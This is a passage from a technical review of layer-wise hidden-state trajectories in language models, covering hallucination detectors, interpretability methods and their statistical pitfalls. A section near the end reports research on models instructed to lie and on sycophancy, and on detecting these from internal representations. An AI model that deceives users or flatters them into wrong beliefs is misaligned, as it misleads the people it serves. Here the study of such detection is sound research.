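| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Average log-probability | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

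In a rerun where the model wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions, DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. This drop is the best evidence that the answers supplied with HaluEval contain cues to which are correct.

The TXTEMB result is harder to interpret. The printed formula compares the two answers in a pair with each other, so it yields one value per pair, and that value can't be used to identify which answer is wrong. The code presumably compares each response with the reference. A correct response identical to the reference then gets the maximum similarity, which almost guarantees a high AUROC. A detector could exploit this only if its prompt also contained the reference.

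The presence of both answers in the prompt may be specific to the PARALLAX set-up, since *aiXamine* (2025) describes each HaluEval prompt as containing either factual or hallucinated content. The wrong answers could still differ in style from the correct ones, because ChatGPT wrote them on instruction (*HaluEval*, 2023).

### The path or the state

SAPLMA is the simplest of the three trained classifiers. It applies logistic regression to the hidden state of the last token at one layer. DRIFT averages the hidden states over the response at four depths (60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of the layers) and compares every pair of these layers. For layers $a$ and $b$, it records

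$$\phi_{ab}=\big[\,h_b-h_a,\ \cos(h_a,h_b),\ \lVert h_b-h_a\rVert\,\big]$$

For Llama-3.3-70B, whose states have 8,192 entries, DRIFT's logistic regression takes 8,194 numbers for each pair of layers. Four layers make six pairs, so the full input has 49,164 numbers. On HaluBench, DRIFT scored 0.915 and SAPLMA scored 0.911.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu then removed the differences between layers. DRIFT-concat places the averaged hidden states side by side and trains the same kind of classifier on them. It also scored 0.911 on HaluBench. These are the averages over all twelve models:

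| Dataset | DRIFT | SAPLMA | DRIFT-concat |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluBench | 0.879 | 0.879 | 0.883 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.669 | 0.706 | 0.718 |

DRIFT-concat beat DRIFT for all twelve models on TruthfulQA and for eight on HaluBench, with one tie. For these classifiers, the positions of the hidden states were at least as useful as their movement.

Algebra explains part of this result. A logistic regression gives each input a weight, and

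$$w\cdot(h_b-h_a)=w\cdot h_b-w\cdot h_a$$

A classifier that receives the states from every layer can use any difference between them, but the differences alone aren't enough to recover the states, because adding the same vector to every state leaves all differences unchanged.

DRIFT-concat also leaves out the layer at 85% depth, so the comparison changes two things at once. The omission probably put DRIFT-concat at a disadvantage, because that layer scored highest in a test of single layers on HaluBench, at 0.898, compared with 0.741 for the layer at 20% depth.

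The ablation provides less evidence about step sizes and angles, because they account for only 12 of DRIFT's 49,164 inputs and the classifier may have given them little weight. PULSE uses only relative steps and angles, and it did better than a full-state classifier on unfamiliar biology questions. Path measures might therefore transfer better even if they add nothing on familiar data. PARALLAX doesn't settle this, because its transfer experiments cover only DRIFT.

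### Which label-free methods failed

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that every label-free method performs near chance on freely generated text. The established label-free detectors did score between 0.49 and 0.55 on RAGTruth, but not all of the HaluBench results fit this conclusion, because MIND and three other methods reached 0.67.

HalluShift's AUROC of 0.31 on HaluBench is well below the 0.5 expected by chance. The representations of hallucinated responses apparently changed direction less between the two layers, the opposite of what the score assumes. Reversing the sign of the score would raise the AUROC to 0.69, still below TXTEMB's 0.77.

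This comparison also uses a reduced version of HalluShift, a single cosine distance between the states at 60% and 85% depth. The published method measures changes between many pairs of layers, adds attention and output probabilities, and trains a classifier on all of them. The Chain-of-Embedding (CoE) scores and token count were not among the 22 methods, so PARALLAX provides no direct evidence for or against CoE. Apart from SelfCheckGPT, the label-free methods ran only on Llama-3.3-70B, and one model is not enough to conclude that they fail in every type of model.

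### Who wrote the responses

A trajectory can reveal a model's mistake only if the researcher records the trajectory from that model. PARALLAX probably doesn't meet this condition. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains nearly 18,000 responses to questions with supplied documents, in which people marked the hallucinations. *LUMINA* (2025) lists the six models that wrote the responses: three sizes of Llama 2, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. None of these is among the twelve models in PARALLAX.

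Hussain and Kantarcioglu use these human labels and report no new human labelling, so their RAGTruth hidden states most likely come from Llama-3.3-70B reading another model's response. The same may be true of HaluBench, because they list a single sample of 250 correct and 250 hallucinated responses for all twelve models. If each model had written its own answers, the number of errors would differ between models.

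Running one model on another model's text is a reasonable way to check the text, but it can't show whether the trajectory of the model that wrote it was unusual when it made the error. Other studies have avoided this problem. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) uses only the four open models that wrote RAGTruth responses. *LEMON* (2026) extends RAGTruth to three further models by generating new responses and using a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, to label them.

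Mixing answers from several models creates another shortcut. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that the share of hallucinated answers in the question-answering part of RAGTruth ranges from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B. Ranking the answers only by the hallucination rate of the model that wrote them would give an AUROC of about 0.72. A classifier could come close to this by recognising each model's style, without detecting any errors. DRIFT's score of only 0.47 on the PARALLAX sample is surprising if that sample mixes models.

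### Labels, rounding and conflicting numbers

An automated judge from PatronusAI labeled each HaluBench response as pass or fail. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025) prints the instructions for Lynx, one of PatronusAI's judges. Lynx fails any answer that adds information to the supplied document or contradicts it, so a true answer can fail. A high AUROC against such labels shows agreement with the judge on whether the document supports the answer.

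All models ran with weights rounded to 4 bits, which allowed the largest ones to fit in memory. Rounding errors could affect a small difference between two hidden states more than they affect either state, which might put DRIFT at a disadvantage. Hussain and Kantarcioglu don't compare their results with those from 16-bit weights. For Qwen3-32B on TruthfulQA, the 4-bit run produced invalid numbers at all four of DRIFT's layers, so they repeated it with 8-bit weights.

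Several of their results also conflict:

- The text puts all methods between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the results table has 0.78 for one method, activation variance, and 0.39 for another, PRISM.
- A diagram describes TXTEMB as being at chance on HaluBench, where the table has 0.77.
- DRIFT's AUROC on HaluBench is 0.915 in the main results but 0.804 in the transfer experiments, where training and testing also both use HaluBench.

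Hussain and Kantarcioglu say they tested on a held-out 20% of each dataset, which would be 100 HaluBench responses. With 100 responses, an AUROC of 0.915 has a 95% interval of roughly ±0.06. They report a narrower interval, 0.889 to 0.938, which is consistent with testing on all 500 responses. They may have used cross-validation on the whole dataset, which would be legitimate but is not what they describe.

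Activation variance scored 0.27 on TruthfulQA, possibly because of how the data was split. Hussain and Kantarcioglu explain that the model repeats common myths confidently, so its hidden states vary little between samples. But the method trains a classifier on labelled examples, and that classifier should learn that low variance indicates an error. Each TruthfulQA question comes with a right and a wrong answer, and both would share the samples drawn for that question. If one answer is in the training set and the other in the test set, a classifier that has memorized the question will predict the wrong label. Keeping all answers to a question on the same side of the split prevents this.

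### New datasets and languages

A classifier trained on one dataset may fail on another. DRIFT scored 0.804 on HaluBench when trained on HaluBench, 0.586 when trained on TruthfulQA, and 0.307 when trained on RAGTruth. It scored 0.725 when trained on HaluEval, even though Hussain and Kantarcioglu place HaluEval and HaluBench in different categories.

*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tested transfer on responses written by the examined models themselves. Six models with roughly 4 to 14 billion parameters answered questions from TruthfulQA, in English and in Arabic translation, and from HalluScore, a separate Arabic dataset. GPT-4o labelled the responses, and its labels matched a human annotator's on 91.1% of 180 responses. The detector, which extends HalluShift, uses a small neural network whose inputs are changes between layers, measured at every second layer, and attention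 and probability features. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the six models.

| Trained on | Tested on English TruthfulQA | Tested on Arabic TruthfulQA | Tested on HalluScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| English TruthfulQA | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Arabic TruthfulQA | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| HalluScore | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

On average, changing the language reduced performance more than changing the dataset within Arabic, but the effect varied widely between models. For Silma, an Arabic-focused model, the AUROC on Arabic TruthfulQA fell from 0.79 to 0.43 when the training data was in English, while for Phi-4-mini it stayed at 0.78. In the cross-language tests, the researchers also rescaled the test features using the whole test set, so a service that checks one answer at a time would first need to collect a batch of answers in the new language.

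Phi-4-mini's detector has an F1 score of 0.98 on HalluScore but an AUROC of only 0.57. The F1 score is high because nearly all of the model's answers on HalluScore were hallucinations.

The distances between layers depended heavily on the model. Alansari and colleagues converted each hidden state into a probability distribution and calculated the Wasserstein distance between layers. This distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. It peaked around the middle layers in Allam, grew gradually in Ministral, and spiked early in Qwen2.5 and Silma. Within each model, the curves for hallucinated and correct answers were similar.

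Cosine similarity separated the two groups better, especially in the upper layers. Both observations come from plots of representative examples, so they are weaker evidence than an AUROC. Still, they show how a classifier trained on data pooled from several models could identify the model from its distance curve and predict that model's usual error rate. Alansari and colleagues trained a separate detector for each model, which avoids this problem, but they did not test whether a detector transfers to a new model.

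### A preregistered test

For *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, Cochran (2026) registered hypotheses and success criteria before the main runs. The study tracks a trajectory across the steps of a written solution, not across layers. After each step, a program samples five short continuations and calculates the entropy of their final answers. An earlier study had reported that a solution is more likely to be right if this entropy never rises from one step to the next, and that the size of the total fall doesn't matter.

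The first part held up. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solutions without a rise were more accurate than the rest by 9.6 percentage points on GSM8K and 27.5 on MATH-500. For the second part, Cochran had registered in advance that the correlation between the total fall and correctness should be between −0.10 and 0.10. It was −0.018 on GSM8K but 0.414 on MATH-500, which Cochran could not reinterpret as a weak relationship because the limit was already set.

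The entropy at the last step alone, a simple baseline, had a higher AUROC than the yes-or-no measure of the trajectory's shape in all eight combinations of model and dataset, and a higher AUROC than the number of rises in seven. For Qwen on MATH-500, the AUROCs were 0.771 for the last-step entropy, 0.690 for the number of rises and 0.569 for the yes-or-no measure.

Part of this advantage arises because the same five continuations determine both the final entropy and the majority answer that is judged right or wrong. When Cochran instead used the answer in the original solution for 100 of the problems, the AUROC of the final entropy fell from 0.772 to 0.698, still above the 0.660 for the number of rises.

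Truncation could also create a false effect. The program stopped each solution after 600 tokens, which cut off 36.0% of Qwen's solutions on MATH-500. An unfinished solution tends to have high final entropy and a wrong answer, so the limit alone could link entropy with correctness. Cochran repeated the experiment with a limit of 1,280 tokens, which cut off only 3.2%. The correlation between the total fall in entropy and correctness increased, with a 95% interval from 0.423 to 0.568, so truncation doesn't explain it.

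Reasoning models are harder to fit within a token limit. In a sample of 50 MATH-500 problems, the 600-token limit cut off 58% of the solutions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and a limit of 4,096 still cut off 22%. Cochran also blames the limit for this model's low accuracy on GSM8K (34%). But the limit cut off just 18% of solutions in a sample of 50 GSM8K problems, so something else must have contributed, perhaps the 150-token limit on the continuations.

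A rule registered in advance can still be flawed. In Cochran's study, the prompt told the models to put each step on its own line, but the program recognised a new step only after a blank line. Mistral-7B often left no blank lines, and Cochran had to exclude 14.0% of its GSM8K problems because they had fewer than two usable steps.

Cochran calculated uncertainty by resampling problems, which doesn't capture how much the results would change in a second run. In two runs of Qwen on MATH-500 with different token limits, the answers were both right or both wrong for 76% of the problems. Only 3% of the trajectories were identical. A trajectory study that relies on sampled answers therefore needs several runs as well as many problems.

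### How length alone can create an effect

Suppose each token's hidden state takes a step between two layers that has two parts. One part has length 3 and is the same for all tokens. The other has length 40 and points in a different direction for each token, at right angles to all the others. If a researcher first averages the hidden states over an answer of $T$ tokens, the average moves by

$$\sqrt{3^2+\frac{40^2}{T}}$$

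This is 5.0 for an answer of 100 tokens and 3.6 for one of 400. Correct and wrong answers follow the same rule, so movement contains no information about correctness beyond length. Now suppose that the model is right more often when it writes short answers:

| Answer length | Correct | Wrong | Step of the average state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 80 | 20 | 5.0 |
| 400 tokens | 40 | 60 | 3.6 |

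The average step is 4.5 for correct answers and 4.0 for wrong ones. Ranking the answers by step size gives an AUROC of 0.71, which could be mistaken for evidence that representations move further when the model is right.

The first two checks expose the error, because ranking shorter answers higher gives the same AUROC of 0.71, and step size has an AUROC of 0.5 within each length group. Measuring each token's step before averaging also removes the effect in this example, because every token moves by 40.1.

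A token limit makes the false effect larger. If the program stops every answer at 200 tokens, none of the 100 long answers reaches its conclusion, so they all count as wrong. Their average state now moves by 4.1, still less than the 5.0 for short answers. All 80 correct answers are short, but only 20 of the 120 wrong ones are, so the AUROC of step size rises to 0.92.

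## What trajectories show about internal computation

A trajectory score can predict errors even if nobody knows what the layers compute. Distances, angles and lens readings can show at most that an answer is present in the hidden state. Many researchers also say that a model produces the answer at one layer, uses it at another and makes it final at a third. The claims that the model uses the answer and makes it final need experiments that change a hidden state and record the effect on the output.

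### Present, used, decided

In the Polish example, the logit lens read "Poland" from GPT-2 Medium after layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onwards. Each of the three claims about that run needs its own test:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Test in the Polish example |
|---|---|---|
| The state contains the information | A lens or classifier recovers it from new examples, better than from controls | Read "Poland" from the state after layer 18 |
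| A later layer uses it | Changing only this information changes the output as expected, and an unrelated change of equal size doesn't | Swap the part that encodes "Poland" for the part that encodes "France" and look for "Paris" |
| The model has "decided" | The answer survives when all other positions come from a different prompt | Copy the last token's state after layer 19 into a run about another country and look for "Warsaw" |

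A distance or an angle alone doesn't show that particular information is present, because a state can move equally far towards "Warsaw" or "Kraków". A lens can distinguish these two cases, and whatever it reads from the residual stream reaches the output unless later layers cancel it.

Later layers sometimes cancel a correct answer that appears in intermediate layers. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short family stories and asked for the relationship between two of the people. On stories that required combining ten relationships, the logit lens decoded the right answer from intermediate layers of Phi-4-Reasoning up to 50% of the time. The model's final prediction was right only 10% of the time, and was often a blank made of underscores. Curth and colleagues attribute this partly to the prompt, which lacked the model's chat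 format.

A trained probe can also find information before the model has turned it into a prediction. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. The probes did best in the middle layers, where the logit lens still gave a spread-out distribution. Lad and colleagues suggest that the model has the meaning by then but doesn't yet use it for prediction. The lens can't confirm that the meaning is still unused, since a middle layer could already be using it to compute something the lens can't read.

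*Before the Word* (2026) combines evidence from read-outs and causal patching. It tests small models on descriptions that leave out the name of the thing described. In the middle layers, the hidden state was much closer to the state for the missing name than to those for ten matched control names. Under a preregistered rule, a layer counted only if a read-out and causal patching agreed, which happened in the middle layers. Some early layers had formally passed the test for the first appearance of the name, but their states had no effect on the output. A second read-out method, which uses the model to express a hidden state in words, did not meet the rule.

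### Similar by construction

Residual connections make adjacent hidden states similar even when every layer contributes something new. Suppose the stream starts at zero and each layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to all earlier ones. The state after layer $\ell$ then has length $\sqrt{\ell}$, and the similarity between neighbours is

$$\cos(h_{\ell-1},h_\ell)=\sqrt{\frac{\ell-1}{\ell}}$$

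In the example, the similarity between a layer and the one before it is 0.87 at layer 4 and 0.97 at layer 20. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) labels some layers "idle" because this similarity exceeds 95%. That rule would label every layer in the example from the eleventh onwards idle, although each adds a direction that no other layer has used.

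The small differences between neighbouring states also add up. In the example, the states after layers 1 and 25 have a similarity of only 0.2. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) reports that neighbouring states in a real model are also very similar and that the changes accumulate over depth.

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, calculated how strong this effect is. They summarise the similarity $s_{ij}$ between every pair of layers in one number, which can be written as

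$$D_{\text{eff}}=\frac{L}{1+\frac{2}{L}\sum_{i<j}s_{ij}}$$

The effective depth is $L$ if no two layers resemble each other and 1 if all are the same. If the layers' updates are equally large and uncorrelated, the similarity measure gives $s_{ij}=i/j$, and the formula reduces to $2L/(L+1)$. A 32-layer model would then have an effective depth of 1.94 even though all 32 layers contribute something different, so effective depth is not a count of the layers in use.

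In 15 of 16 language models, the effective depth was 20–44% below this reference. Gahtan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to correlated updates, where layers partly write in the same directions, and they warn against interpreting the gap as unused depth. The exception was Gemma-3-12B, whose effective depth was 17.6% above the reference but fell below it when they rescaled all tokens to the same length before averaging.

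The size of an update is also a poor guide to its importance. As the margin calculation implies, a small update can put a rival ahead of the top token if it points directly against the direction that increases the top token's lead, while a much larger update at right angles to that direction leaves their order unchanged. In an early layer, a small update can also change which words a later attention layer copies from, and the effect may then grow.

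### Which part of a late state sets the prediction

In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) combined measurements of angle and distance with interventions. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B to complete sentences such as "Four months from March is". Combining twelve intervals with twelve starting months gave 144 prompts. Llama completed 95% of them correctly, Mistral 85% and Qwen 70%.

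To shift a model from one month to another, Haim and McNamee averaged the hidden states for each month at a given layer and added the difference between two months' averages. When they did this at the starting month in the prompt, the preferred answer changed mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers. At the last token, they grouped the states by the month the model was about to predict, and the shift worked mainly in the last third. They conclude that the models first process the context and then form the prediction.

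They also compared the states of different tokens at the same layer, using 1,000 Wikipedia passages. In the late layers, but not the early ones, states separated by a smaller angle tended to have more similar next-token distributions. Straight-line distance had no stable relationship with the predictions at any depth, because it also depends on the lengths of the states, which vary from token to token.

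The last experiment changed a state's direction and length separately. One intervention gave the state the average direction for another month and kept its length, while the other kept its direction and gave it that month's average length. Changing the direction at the last token shifted the answer in the late layers, but changing the length had no effect anywhere.

This supports the causal claim that, in the late layers, changing the direction of the last token's state is enough to change which month these models predict. It doesn't validate the use of angular change in a trajectory score, because Haim and McNamee measured angles between different texts at one layer, whereas a trajectory score uses angles between layers for one text.

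The result for length follows partly from the architecture, because RMSNorm removes the length of the last state before the output matrix in all three models. Haim and McNamee describe length as a temperature that makes the distribution sharper or flatter, but their formula omits this normalisation. The intervention may also have been very weak, because replacing one average length with another changes almost nothing if the states for different months have similar lengths.

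They also propose that length encodes contextual information that doesn't determine the prediction. Their evidence is that lengths vary between tokens without following the predictions, but variation alone doesn't show that length contains information. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that probes given only a state's length were close to chance on every concept tested, while probes given states rescaled to length 1 did almost as well as probes given the raw states. Length could still encode something other than the concepts tested.

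Replacing the direction of the starting month's state failed at every layer. Haim and McNamee had predicted this and take it as evidence that early angles don't control the answer. But the result is hard to explain. Before the first layer, every "June" has the same embedding, so giving "March" the direction of "June" there is almost the same as writing "June" in the prompt, which should change the answer. The swap should work nearly as well at the first few layers. The experiment needs to be replicated before anyone concludes that early directions have no causal role.

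### Deleting and swapping layers

In 2024, Lad and colleagues deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models, or swapped two adjacent layers, and compared the predictions with those of the intact model. The models kept 72–95% of their top-1 accuracy. That range evidently excludes deletion of the first layer, which ruined the predictions of every model and left a nearly uniform distribution over tokens. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one.

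These results show again that size and importance differ. The feed-forward updates were largest towards the end of the network, yet the first layer was the one that no model could do without. (The first update may still be large compared with the short embedding it is added to.)

From this and other measurements, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages of inference:

- Detokenization: early layers join word fragments and neighbouring words into units, with attention concentrated on nearby tokens.
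- Feature engineering: the model builds up meaning, as in the "bank" probes, with little progress towards the next token.
- Prediction ensembling: from about the middle, many neurons that each promote certain tokens combine into a prediction.
- Residual sharpening: in the last layers, neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them, and the distribution narrows.

The last stage was tested by running blocks of layers twice. Repeating blocks from the second half of the model lowered the entropy of the output, as expected if the last stage sharpens the prediction.

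The deletions are causal evidence about how much the output depends on each layer, but weaker evidence about what each layer does. Deleting a middle layer may have little effect because its neighbours compensate, and the effect would be just as small whether the layer built features or combined predictions. Lad and colleagues call the stages a hypothesis and add that the boundaries are approximate, that several stages may occur within one layer, and that individual tokens may follow a different course from the average.

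### Stages found or imposed

Two years later, Lombardo and colleagues divided the layers of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models into three phases. They trained a tuned lens for each layer and identified the directions that its correction matrix $A_\ell$ changes most. These directions indicate where in the hidden state the lens finds information about the next token. Their similarity between neighbouring layers rose at first, stayed fairly level and fell towards the final layers.

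In the first phase, about 20% of the depth, the hidden states spread into more dimensions. The final token was the lens's top prediction at 20–35% of positions, compared with about 1% for the plain logit lens. In the second phase, 59% of the depth, the number of dimensions stayed stable and the lens's predictions shifted further toward the final token. In the last 21%, updates grew up to tenfold and concentrated on fewer directions, and the plain logit lens's rate rose to 30–50%.

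Lombardo and colleagues conclude that the model represents several candidate tokens in the hidden state early, uses most of its layers to select one, and then encodes it in a form that the output matrix can read. Lad and colleagues saw little progress towards the next token in the early layers, but they used the logit lens, while Lombardo and colleagues used a trained lens. This could explain the difference, because the trained lens's early predictions may partly reflect a bias towards common tokens, as they do in other models.

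Studies that divide the network into stages agree on neither their number nor all of their boundaries:

| Study | Main measure | Stages | Boundaries (share of depth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues | Deletions, attention, logit lens, neuron types | 4 | Approximate, one near 50% |
| Pandey and colleagues | Similarity between adjacent states | 3 | 25% and 75% |
| Lombardo and colleagues | Similarity between lens corrections | 3 | About 20% and 79% |
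| Haim and McNamee | Effect of interventions | 2 | About 67% |

The method of Lombardo and colleagues always returns three phases, because it splits the similarity curve at the middle and places one bend in each half, at the point farthest from a straight line between the ends of that half. It would find three phases even in a parabola, which rises and falls smoothly and has none. If the parabola has height $4x(1-x)$ at relative depth $x$, the straight line in the left half has height $2x$, and the gap between them is $2x-4x^2$, which is largest at $x=0.25$. The right half is a mirror image, so the method divides the parabola into phases of 25%, 50% and 25%. The published averages of 20%, 59% and 21% aren't far from that.

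The evidence for the division is that curves with a single peak fit the similarity profiles well. This supports one rise and one fall, but it doesn't show that three phases describe the profile better than two or four. Some of the final fall may also have a simpler cause, since the lens has little left to correct near the output and noise may determine the leading directions of $A_\ell$ there.

The way the phases change with model depth is better evidence that they aren't just a product of the method. A stretched parabola would keep its bends at 25% and 75% of the depth, so all three phases would grow with the number of layers. In the Qwen2.5 models, the last phase stayed the same length at every model depth, and the first grew by only about one layer for every nine added. The OLMo2 models are weaker evidence because their first phase grew by 0.26 layers per added layer, almost exactly the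 0.25 expected from a parabola. A final phase of fairly constant length therefore seems real in these models. The early boundary is doubtful, and the accuracy of the lens changes smoothly across both boundaries.

The late change also has independent support. Haim and McNamee found it with interventions, and in the family stories used by Curth and colleagues, relationship words became readable about two-thirds of the way through every model they tested. Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretation of the phases is correlational and suggest testing it with patching. Researchers could first use the lens corrections to set the phase boundaries, then check whether the effect of interventions on new prompts changes at those layers.

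### Directions that rotate apart

Path length and turning angle are single numbers that don't capture what the movement represents. Yang and colleagues kept some of that information by tracking directions with a known meaning. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct true and false statements, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie. For each instruction, they defined a factuality direction at every layer as the difference between the average state for true statements and the average for false ones. The honest and lying directions were nearly parallel in the early layers, began to separate around layer 9 of 32, and pointed almost opposite ways by the end.

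A similar reversal appeared when the model had to say whether an object was on the left from the viewpoint of a person sitting opposite. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model first retrieves a fact and then transforms it to suit the task.

Such a rotation can arise without anything rotating. Suppose the factuality direction has two parts: $t$ for whether the statement is true and $a$ for whether the model will answer "True". An honest model gives $(t,a)$. A lying model gives $(t,-a)$, because it answers "False" to true statements. The cosine between the two directions is

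$$\frac{t^2-a^2}{t^2+a^2}$$

In early layers, the model hasn't prepared an answer, so the answer part $a$ is 0 and the cosine between the directions is 1. The cosine falls to 0 when $a$ equals the truth part $t$, and to −0.8 when $a$ is three times $t$. The directions appear to move apart because later layers add the answer part, while the truth part stays the same. The researchers kept only trials in which the model lied as instructed, so some reversal by the last layer was almost unavoidable if the states came from the position that produces the answer. The informative findings are that the early directions agree and begin to separate around layer 9.

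The rotation score is the largest drop in cosine from any layer in the first half to any layer in the second, from 0 to 2. Because it takes a maximum over many pairs of layers, noise alone can make it large. Yang and colleagues tested it by shuffling the true and false labels 10,000 times:

| Task | Average rotation score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | 1.447 | below 0.0001 |
| Viewpoint | 1.402 | below 0.0001 |
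| Sycophancy | 1.162 | 0.632 |
| Hallucination | 0.881 | 0.0003 |

The paper presents sycophancy (agreeing with a user's wrong opinion) as another case of rotation, and hallucination as a control without rotation. But in the test, the result for hallucination is significant and the result for sycophancy isn't. The few prompts on which the model mostly failed to lie also scored 1.03. A score of about 1 is therefore weak evidence of rotation, while the results for lying and viewpoint are much stronger.

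To look for a cause, Yang and colleagues copied the output of individual attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) from lying runs into honest ones. Copying a handful of heads in the middle layers both pushed the answer towards a lie and produced rotation, while copying randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. They conclude that the behaviour and the rotation share a cause, not that one produces the other. In the two-part example, anything that reverses the answer also rotates the direction.

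The study also tracked single runs along three axes: true against false, honest against lying, and successful against failed lies. In failed lies, where the model was instructed to lie but told the truth, its path followed the successful lies on the honest-lying axis and the honest runs on the success axis. These matches aren't circular, because the failed lies weren't used to define the honest-lying axis and the honest runs weren't used to define the success axis. Path length alone couldn't have separated the instruction from the outcome.

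A classifier trained on these paths distinguished honest runs, successful lies and failed lies with 90% accuracy, where chance is 33%. Its accuracy was 77% on instructions with new wording. On role-play, such as a salesperson with a motive to mislead, it reached 68% when trained on explicit instructions and 82% when trained on role-play.

These accuracies show that the path contains information about the instruction and the behaviour, but not that any later layer uses the path. Yang and colleagues also give no single-layer comparison, so the path may be no more informative than one well-chosen layer. Part of the task is easy because the honest and lying runs had different instructions in the prompt.

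### Does movement measure effort?

The deep-thinking ratio relies on the plausible idea that changes in late layers are a sign of computational effort. A model has a fixed number of layers per token, and each layer can build only on the results of earlier ones, so the model can run out of layers on a problem that needs many consecutive steps. This may be one reason why writing out intermediate steps helps, since each new token gives the model another pass through the layers. If hard steps need more layers than easy ones, their predictions should form in later layers.

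Curth and colleagues tested this with family stories, using single-word answers and chains of two to ten relationships. In the largest models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the right answer became readable several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference. The evidence was clearer in models trained further on the task, especially when the training didn't have to preserve general language ability.

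They also used patching to follow information between words. They changed one relationship in a story, then restored the original hidden state at one word and one layer. If restoring the changed word's state at layer 15 brings back the original answer, the last token hasn't finished collecting that information by then. It has finished by the layer where restoring its own state brings back the answer. With longer chains, models generally began to pass information between words earlier and spent more layers on it. A model can therefore use more layers by starting sooner, which a measure of how late predictions settle would miss.

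Curth and colleagues call the evidence for models not trained on the task limited. Longer chains also come with longer stories, so some of the difference attributed to chain length may come from processing more text. Adding sentences irrelevant to the relationship would separate the effect of chain length from that of text length.

Other results count against the effort reading. As Curth and colleagues summarise them, Csordás and colleagues (2025) found that the second half of the layers contributes much less to the residual stream than the first, and found no sign that later layers combine partial results on multi-step questions. Hu and colleagues (2025) found no systematic difference in relative depth use between easy and hard tasks, from everyday language to mathematics contests. Both studies averaged over all tokens in an answer, which could hide a difference at the few tokens where the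 hard steps occur.

"Effort" is a misleading word for what trajectories show, because every token passes through the same layers and nothing within one pass corresponds to trying harder. Ordinary training also gives a model no reason to settle an easy prediction in an early layer. A late change in the representation could be the end of a long computation or a simple copying step in a late layer, and the trajectory looks the same in both cases.

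"Effort" could be defined testably as the number of layers a correct answer needs. Researchers could skip the same block of late layers on easy and hard questions and compare how many correct answers become wrong in each group. The two groups would need similar final margins, because hard questions tend to have narrower margins and any disturbance would flip more of their answers. If skipping the layers still made more correct answers wrong among tokens that settle late, late settling would indicate that a prediction needs more layers.
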